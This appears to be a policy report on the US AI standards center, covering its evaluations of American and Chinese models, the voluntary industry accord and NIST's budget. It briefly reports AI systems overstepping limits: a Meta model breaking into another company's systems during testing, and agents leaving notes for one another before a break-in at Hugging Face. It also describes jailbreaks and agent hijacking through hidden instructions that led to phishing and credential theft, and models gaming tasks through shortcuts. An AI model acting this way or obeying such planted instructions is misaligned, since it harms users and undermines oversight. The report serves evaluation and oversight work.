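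Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would end up "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It's hard to see how they could, because OpenAI, for example, cannot inspect Anthropic's controls and would learn of a failure there only if Anthropic disclosed it or the damage became public.

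The government's own monitoring took shape slowly. Trump at first spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, as a State Department spokesman told Gold in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). It had formally adopted a charter by October 15, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). By early November, the administration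 still had not said how it would monitor what the companies did under the accord, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The first deadlines came on December 3, after the task force met the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a first compliance review by independent board members. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

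These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they reveal little about the audit's quality. The reported terms do not specify what the auditor must be allowed to see or whether the public will learn the results. An auditor of internal controls also does different work from the center. It might confirm that a company tests each model before launch to see whether it helps with chemical weapons, but lack the expertise to judge the model's answers. None of the officials Stan named at the December meeting works for NIST, and the reported commitments give the center no part in choosing auditors or reading their reports.

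### Who takes part

The three arrangements have different members. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in all three, if attending the August briefing counts as taking an interest in the framework. Several other large companies are not in all three.

| Company | Agreement with the center announced by May 2026 | Named as attending the August 4 briefing | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
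| OpenAI | Yes (2024, later revised) | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes (2024, later revised) | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes (2026, Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Yes (2026) | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes (2026) | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | No |

Meta is the most important company missing from the first column. Nolan reported in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, after an outside testing firm misconfigured the setup and gave the model internet access. A model that capable is an obvious candidate for testing by the center. Meta may have let the government see its models without announcing an agreement. Attending a briefing does not show that a company later submitted anything.

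Chinese developers are outside all three arrangements. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the best American ones, and the center can test them only after their public release. More money would let it test them faster, but neither money nor a better agreement with American companies would give it earlier access.

### Why companies agree, and what a refusal would cost

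Companies benefit from taking part. They receive advice from people with access to secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, and they can tell a bank or a hospital that the government has examined their model. The three companies that commented on the draft framework could also help shape rules that their competitors had not seen. And a voluntary system that seems to work weakens the case for an approval requirement, which Altman had asked Congress not to impose.

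Neither the agreements' published terms nor the order contains a penalty for refusing to give the center access. The events of June 2026 suggest that a refusal could still have serious consequences. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Forlini reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market. The directive is legally compatible with the order, because the order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models, and another section preserves each department's existing legal powers.

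The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and worked closely with the company before the model's debut on July 9. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Companies would have good reason to show officials a model before launch, because officials had just demonstrated that they could remove one afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

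That label goes a little too far. Most models have reached the market without any such order, and neither Gioino nor Forlini reported that Anthropic had refused to let the government test its models. Anthropic had had an agreement with the center for almost two years, but the agreement did not protect it. If the government can withdraw a model whose developer cooperates, developers gain less from cooperating than it seems, though Anthropic evidently got back to the market by working with officials. In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked the administration what standard it uses to judge a model a national security risk, what legal basis it has for such orders and what recourse companies have. Clear answers would make voluntary testing more attractive, because developers would know what they gain from a good result.

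Voluntary access may also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. A company could honor its agreement and still hand over a model late, leave the model's safeguards on or share few documents. No such case involving the center is public, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many took place before release, how long the testers had or how many models each company submitted.

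Even without delays, access before release can come too late, because developers use their models internally first. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents that had started leaving notes for one another in early May while evaluating an unreleased model. An agreement to test models before public release would not necessarily have given the center access to that model by then. The framework's reported preference for nearly finished versions has the same weakness. It gives testers something close to what customers will use, but leaves testing during the earlier months of internal use to the developer.

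## How the center tests a model and what its tests have found

The most detailed public accounts of how the center tests a model date from late 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Since September 2025, its main published evaluations have covered Chinese models that anyone can download. The center puts the best of those models several months behind the American frontier, but the measured gap depends heavily on choices the testers make before testing begins.

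### One evaluation from start to finish

The testers start with a danger and the kind of person who might cause it. In 2024 the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested a Claude model with its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI divided hacking into nine skills and rated each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) define an "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional experience. The scale goes up to a well-resourced nation state, two levels above the hardest tasks in the test. The results could therefore suggest whether the model would help a beginner, but not whether it would help a foreign intelligence service.

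Next, the testers build tasks or borrow them. For hacking, the center borrowed Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that Stanford University researchers compiled from 40 challenges in four competitions. In each challenge, the player breaks into a system or examines a file to find a hidden string of text. Borrowed tasks often come with human results. The first team to solve the easiest Cybench challenge took two minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took almost 25 hours. But a developer may have trained its model on published solutions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Private tasks reduce that risk, but experts have to write them. The center also works with partners, including the company Scale, which published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes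 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Until then, the center's published work had dealt mostly with hacking and biology, and little with chemistry.

For many tasks, the testers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools. A control program sends the model the task and a record of previous steps. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. Tools can greatly change the result. Without them, the upgraded Claude model did worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. With a programming tool and some biology software, it did slightly better than the experts. An attacker could install the same software, so the higher score is a better measure of the danger.

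The testers also decide which safeguards to leave on. In 2026, the center switched off the filters around American models to measure the most they could do, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It left the filters on when it tested the safeguards themselves. Every model kept its built-in refusal training, so even the scores for maximum ability may be slightly low.

Before the main run, staff try the setup on separate practice tasks and fix problems unrelated to the skill they want to measure. The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, and the formatting errors would have counted as a lack of ability if staff had not addressed them. In their technical report on that model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how staff adjusted the setup, ran all the tests, fixed more of the faults they found and ran everything again.

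The budget can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Each attempt at a Cybench challenge ended after 100 messages. As the number of messages grew, o1 kept solving new challenges after the other models had mostly leveled off, so a lower limit would have reduced its lead. By 2026 the center was limiting several tests by "weighted tokens". Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. The center counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 unique ones, but takes in 10 million in total because each step resends the record of earlier steps. It uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000 weighted tokens. The center allowed 500,000 per task in one software test and a million per task in two harder tests.

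A model's answers vary by chance, so the testers repeat each task. They may report the average success rate of single attempts, called Pass@1, or the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts, called Pass@10. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On Cybench, o1 scored 35% on Pass@1 and 45% on Pass@10. Pass@10 is more relevant to an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, while Pass@1 is more relevant when a first failure would raise an alarm.

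Scoring is simple when the answer is a hidden string. For questions, another model usually grades the answers and a person checks the grades. When the center turned 200 multiple-choice biology questions into open-ended ones, o1 and most of the other models generally did worse, probably because they could no longer eliminate wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379, so the strict scoring may have made the model look less useful to a biologist than it was.

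People then read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, to catch the shortcuts models sometimes use to score without solving a task as intended. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the center review o1's work on the hacking challenges and judged how realistic the tasks were.

A score of 45% is little evidence by itself of how dangerous a model is, so the center runs the same tasks on reference models. If a new model does no better than one that has been on sale for months, it probably adds little risk of that kind. The comparison is fair only if the setup suits all the models equally, and in the Claude test it did not. The testers had tuned their agents for Claude because they wanted to find out whether it might be much more capable than the others, and they were willing to risk overstating its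 lead.

The companies received initial findings before they released the two models. The public got the findings four weeks after the Claude model's release and 13 days after o1's. Both technical reports warn readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes ran their own tests and compared their findings. The table combines the main figures from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* with those in the technical reports. The reference models for the upgraded Claude were its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, the institutes used those three and the upgraded Claude.

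| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model for Claude | o1 | Best reference model for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 Cybench challenges, ten attempts each | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
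| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% means matching the best human result. The other rows give the share of tasks that a model solved.

Neither model was much more dangerous than earlier ones. The clearest advance was on Cybench, where o1 solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. These results are now out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of 285 hacking challenges that the center had picked for their difficulty.

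On the 40 tasks, o1 scored 45%, with a standard error of 8 points, and the best reference models scored 35%, with a standard error of 7.6 points. The testers calculated the standard error by dividing the spread of scores across tasks by roughly the square root of the number of tasks, so it mainly reflects how much the scores might change with a different set of challenges. Although o1 solved more of these 40 tasks, the standard errors are too large to be sure it was better at hacking in general.

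The upgraded Claude appears in both rounds of testing, and its results changed between them. On the British apprentice tasks, it scored 36% in the first report, which counted 14 tasks, and 46% in the second, which counted 13. On the machine-learning test, it scored 57% in November, but the best score among the reference models in December, which included Claude, was only 49%. The setup or the scoring had probably changed, so a ten-point difference between models in these tables is weak evidence that one is more capable.

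In biology, the center used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. With tools where relevant, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than human experts on DNA and protein sequences, matched them on reading tables, and did clearly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. On cloning, o1 matched the experts only when the testers took its most common answer from 20 attempts. None of the questions dealt directly with weapons. The center said it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real risks, and that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would give better evidence.

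The center tested the upgraded Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The jailbreaks worked in most cases. The British institute also routinely got past the safeguards, partly with its own methods. The institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness and that companies may have further protections around a model.

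In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that testers from the center and the British institute had found in their products' protections, and both companies said they had made fixes. These accounts are plausible, though they come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative. A developer has good reason to fix a flaw once someone has demonstrated it, even without an order from the center.

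### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

On September 30, 2025, the center published its first large evaluation of Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and the gap was largest in hacking and software engineering.

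In December the center added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to its evaluations and published the model's scores next to those of earlier models. All the scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
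| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

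NIST wrote in its summary of the DeepSeek evaluation that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in hacking and software engineering. For software repair, that figure seems to be relative, since Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8%, a difference of 12 percentage points, or about 22% more tasks. The gaps on knowledge tests were small. The center called Kimi a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which fits most of the results but understates a gain of almost 14 points on CVE-Bench.

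The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. In simulated environments, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because NIST's summary gives both rates. The hijacking ratio could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%, which would call for different precautions.

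DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The center found that Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. It warned readers not to compare these scores with those in the DeepSeek report because it had added questions since then.

The center's findings on adoption were mixed. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had grown by almost 1,000% since January 2025. But a month after its release, Kimi had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a hobbyist may download it and never use it.

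### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, reported that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a figure in months, CAISI first had to combine the results of many benchmarks into a single measure of ability. It used a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model succeeds is:

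pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The center estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, here from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. Finally, the center looks for an American model with an estimated ability similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. That was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

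The method assumes one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking gets a score in between, which may misrepresent its ability in both. The center weighted five subjects equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Different weights would give a different lag. On the three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, while GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

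DeepSeek's own results put its model level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which suggested a lag of only about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model did well, while the center included several that DeepSeek left out. The center committed to its list before it saw the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad, but those tests may not be the right ones for a particular buyer.

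The latest evaluation in this series covers GLM-5.2. The center finished it on July 8, 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and published it on July 17. The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The table gives percentage scores on six of the nine capability benchmarks. On the other three, all in mathematics, every model in the table scored at least 95%, so those tests could no longer separate them.

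| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
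| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Overall, the center found GLM-5.2 similar in capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. Four months is a short time for defenders, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also remove its refusal training, so the center treated its safeguard results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it.

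GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks with no stated malicious aim. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The biology test measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so some answers may have been wrong.

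GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. The center says it began this work by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as banking and travel. By 2026 it had its own private test. The center tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2 with four malicious goals, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. An automated system then developed new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, so the center claimed only that the model "appears potentially more robust".

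### Criticisms of the method

The choice of comparison models has affected the headlines most. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged in cost as well as performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the cost finding rested on a single pairing, in which GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. In spring 2026, the center compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found the DeepSeek model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

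The center explained in 2026 that it chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left no other candidate. It also published a result that favored DeepSeek, which is evidence against a fixed bias. But seven benchmarks and one rival are a narrow basis for a general statement about cost. A company would learn more by running both models on the particular job it has in mind.

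The comparison of abilities has a similar problem. Most of the American models in these reports are closed, while the Chinese ones are open. A business that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot choose GPT-5, but it can choose gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. In the center's 2025 figures, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests. Comparing each country's best model is the right way to measure a national lead, but it is a poor guide for a buyer who needs open weights. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not distinguish between these uses when he used the DeepSeek evaluation to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

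The safeguard tests also treated the two groups differently. The center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, but tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public. This is realistic for someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately, but the center acknowledged that customers of Z.ai's online service might get different results. In other respects, the center tried to be fair. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's benchmark results to check for errors. It also used the company's preferred prompt for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower.

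Unpublished tasks are valuable because developers cannot train models on them, but they are harder for outsiders to judge. The GLM-5.2 results suggest that keeping tasks private matters. GLM-5.2 scored six points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 36 points below it on PortBench, which the center built and keeps private. Training on public tasks could explain some of the difference between those gaps. But PortBench also tests a different skill, and the public test is easier, which may have limited GPT-5.5's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes without seeing the tasks.

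Outsiders can check most of the capability results for GLM-5.2, because PortBench was the only private benchmark among the nine. The hijacking test was private, and so were the hacking requests and biology questions in the safeguard tests, though the ten attack-building tasks came from ExploitBench, which is public. The center has a good reason to keep malicious requests private, but this makes some of its most alarming findings about Chinese models the hardest for anyone else to confirm. Independent researchers could help by examining the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publishing an opinion on their quality.

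The center's focus on Chinese systems follows the AI Action Plan, and open-weight models are also the easiest to publish on because no developer has to agree to the tests. The reports contain much information about American models, including Mythos Preview's scores with its filters off. In 2024 the institutes publicly reported that jailbreaks had defeated an American model's safeguards in most cases, but the evaluations since then have used American safeguards mainly as a standard that Chinese models fail to meet. Readers could easily conclude that American models are safe, which the results do not show. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, so a broader set of reports looks unlikely soon.

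Short testing periods mostly affect unreleased models. The British institute said it had too little time with o1 to find the limit of the model's abilities. Both institutes expected users to find ways to get better results from the two models after release. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which may have lowered the scores further. For comparison, the center took three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, with access to the model's weights and most of the tests already built. In 2024 the institutes planned to repeat and extend their tests after release, which would partly make up for a short first test, though by then any model they found to be dangerous would already be on the market.

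A short test can show that a model is dangerous, for example if the model builds a working attack in two days. Failing to build one in that time is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it might have succeeded with a better setup or a larger budget. Longer testing would therefore strengthen the center's reassuring findings most.

Even with unlimited testing time, a model's results on test tasks would not fully show how much it could help a real attacker. Both technical reports recommended studies of human uplift. In biology, such a study needs volunteers, a laboratory, and usually a second group that works without the model. Two years later, the methods were still unsettled and NIST's guidance on measuring uplift was only a draft.

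## The center's budget and staff

The center has had about $10 million a year since its founding. In April 2026, before Altman's visit, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise that to about $27 million for fiscal 2027. By early December Congress had not passed the appropriation, and a stopgap law was keeping the center open. The center appears to have only about 20 positions of its own, based on NIST's budget documents, which do not count its staff separately.

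### Fiscal 2024 to 2026

In any fiscal year, the amounts the administration requests, Congress appropriates, and the agency spends may all differ. Agencies track spending through obligations, which they incur when they sign a contract or otherwise commit to a payment. NIST reports obligations for all its AI work together, so the last two columns of the table cover much more than the center.

| Fiscal year | Money for the center | All NIST AI work: appropriated | All NIST AI work: obligated |
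|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $10 million | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | About $10 million, probably carried over | $51.0 million | $38.2 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $56.0 million | $70.0 million (planned) |
| 2027 | About $27 million requested, nothing final | $73.0 million requested | Depends on Congress |

The figures for the first two years are the least certain. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a company blog, gives $10 million as the enacted level for both 2024 and 2025. That matches the institute's reported starting budget. But "enacted" may be misleading for 2025. Congress funded NIST that year through a full-year continuing resolution, which generally holds agencies at their previous level, so the center's $10 million probably just repeated the 2024 level.

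The administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million for fiscal 2026, but Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The House passed the compromise bill 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

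In the explanatory statement that accompanied the bill (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*), Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement across NIST, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for work through the center. Some reports wrongly attribute the whole $55 million to the center.

The $55 million is a minimum that also covers NIST's other AI research and guidance such as its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, while the $10 million is the most the center can receive. NIST could therefore have spent more than $55 million on AI and still given the center less than the $10 million a year it is usually said to get.

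NIST's total funding rose from $1.157 billion to $1.847 billion in 2026, but $663.2 million of the new total went to local projects that members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The center's maximum funding was about 1.2% of the laboratory total.

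A laboratory also has to wait before it can spend an appropriation. Slides that NIST prepared in 2025 show that, after the president signs the law, NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds reach NIST. The 2026 law required these plans within 45 days, or by early March. In their slides of June 16, Gates and Szakal describe the 2026 plan as under review in the executive branch, so the last steps may not have been finished with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

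NIST also obligated only about 75% of its 2025 appropriation for AI, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. For 2026 it planned to obligate $14 million more than Congress had provided in new funding, presumably using money left from earlier years. Vacancies probably explain part of the slow spending, because NIST's AI programs had 81 positions in 2025 but the equivalent of only 67 full-time workers over the year. The center's share of the unspent money is unknown. If the center was also slow to spend, a larger appropriation would take a while to affect its work.

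### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration's 2027 budget request for NIST included only one program increase, of $16.053 million for the center. The administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory funding by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the administration called the cuts to NIST necessary to end "wasteful spending" and accused the agency of having a "radical climate agenda".

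NIST has published two figures for the center's proposed budget. Its budget submission adds about $16 million to an existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Slides by Gates and Szakal show the center's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The difference almost certainly comes from inflation. NIST's total AI funding would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, but $0.947 million of that covers higher costs for existing work. The slides include the entire $17.0 million in the center's budget, while the submission includes only the new program money.

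Neither document explains why the base is $11 million when Congress had set a maximum of $10 million. Inflation may account for this too. In a federal budget, the "base" is the current year's funding plus expected increases in cost. If NIST counted the whole adjustment toward the center, the sum works out exactly:

$10 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27 million

The slides' total of $28 million would then count the adjustment twice, once in the base and once in the increase. This is an inference from the numbers, and it would be an odd way to budget, since the adjustment is supposed to cover all of NIST's AI staff. NIST may instead have added about $1 million from its other funds. Either way, $27 million is the better figure for the request.

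The proposed cuts elsewhere at NIST could weaken the center even if it got its full budget increase. NIST wanted the increase partly for tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats. The same budget would cut NIST's biotechnology program by 35% and its cybersecurity and privacy program by $4.5 million. NIST planned to keep all the positions in both programs, so the center could still ask their scientists for help, but those scientists would have less money for equipment, supplies and outside research.

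The Congressional Research Service was already analyzing the administration's request for the center on April 30, and Altman came to Washington on June 3, so OpenAI's lobbying in June cannot explain the request. OpenAI was asking Congress to support an idea that was already in the president's budget, though Altman may have wanted a larger sum than the administration did.

Others had asked for money before Altman did. On April 21, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its subcommittee for Commerce, Justice and Science. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked Congress to increase funding for both NIST and the center but named no amount. Support for the center therefore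 extended well beyond OpenAI, although some signers, such as Workday, sell AI products and could benefit from NIST's standards.

### What Congress had done by December

On May 13, also before Altman's visit, the House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28, as it announced in *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, a critical summary by the committee's Democrats, puts the bill's funding for NIST's laboratory programs at about $725 million. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than even the administration wanted.

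The Democrats' summary gives no separate figure for the center. Under the House bill, NIST could pay for the full raise only by taking money from other programs. If its AI work received the requested $73 million, the rest of its laboratory programs would have about $652 million, down 17% from about $788 million in 2026. Members of Congress who like the center may be reluctant to pay for its growth this way, and NIST's managers would have to defend the choice to scientists whose budgets were shrinking.

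Outside NIST's laboratories, the House bill keeps the $175 million program that advises small manufacturers, which the administration wanted to end, and adds $274.6 million for local projects. These items bring NIST's total to $1.3 billion, but neither funds AI testing.

Senate appropriators released their bill much later than the House, in mid-November, six weeks after the fiscal year had started. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST's total at $1.1 billion and also gives no amount for the center. The summary does not say whether that total includes local projects, so the Senate is not necessarily offering NIST less than the House. Without those projects, the House bill gives NIST about $1.03 billion and the 2026 law gave it about $1.18 billion.

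The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NIST and two other agencies, as part of an effort to make the country more competitive. That language is consistent with either a large increase in the center's budget or none.

Meanwhile the government was operating under another continuing resolution, due to expire on December 11. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November 19 post by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, gave that date and described funding levels as still unsettled. It also found that the Senate would keep most civilian research accounts near their 2026 levels, which would let NIST expand the center with smaller cuts to other laboratories.

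Under a continuing resolution, the center presumably gets money at about the 2026 rate. Such laws also usually stop agencies from starting new activities, so NIST could not simply begin hiring for the larger center it had described to Congress. The authorization bills would not change that, since the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would only be a target for appropriators.

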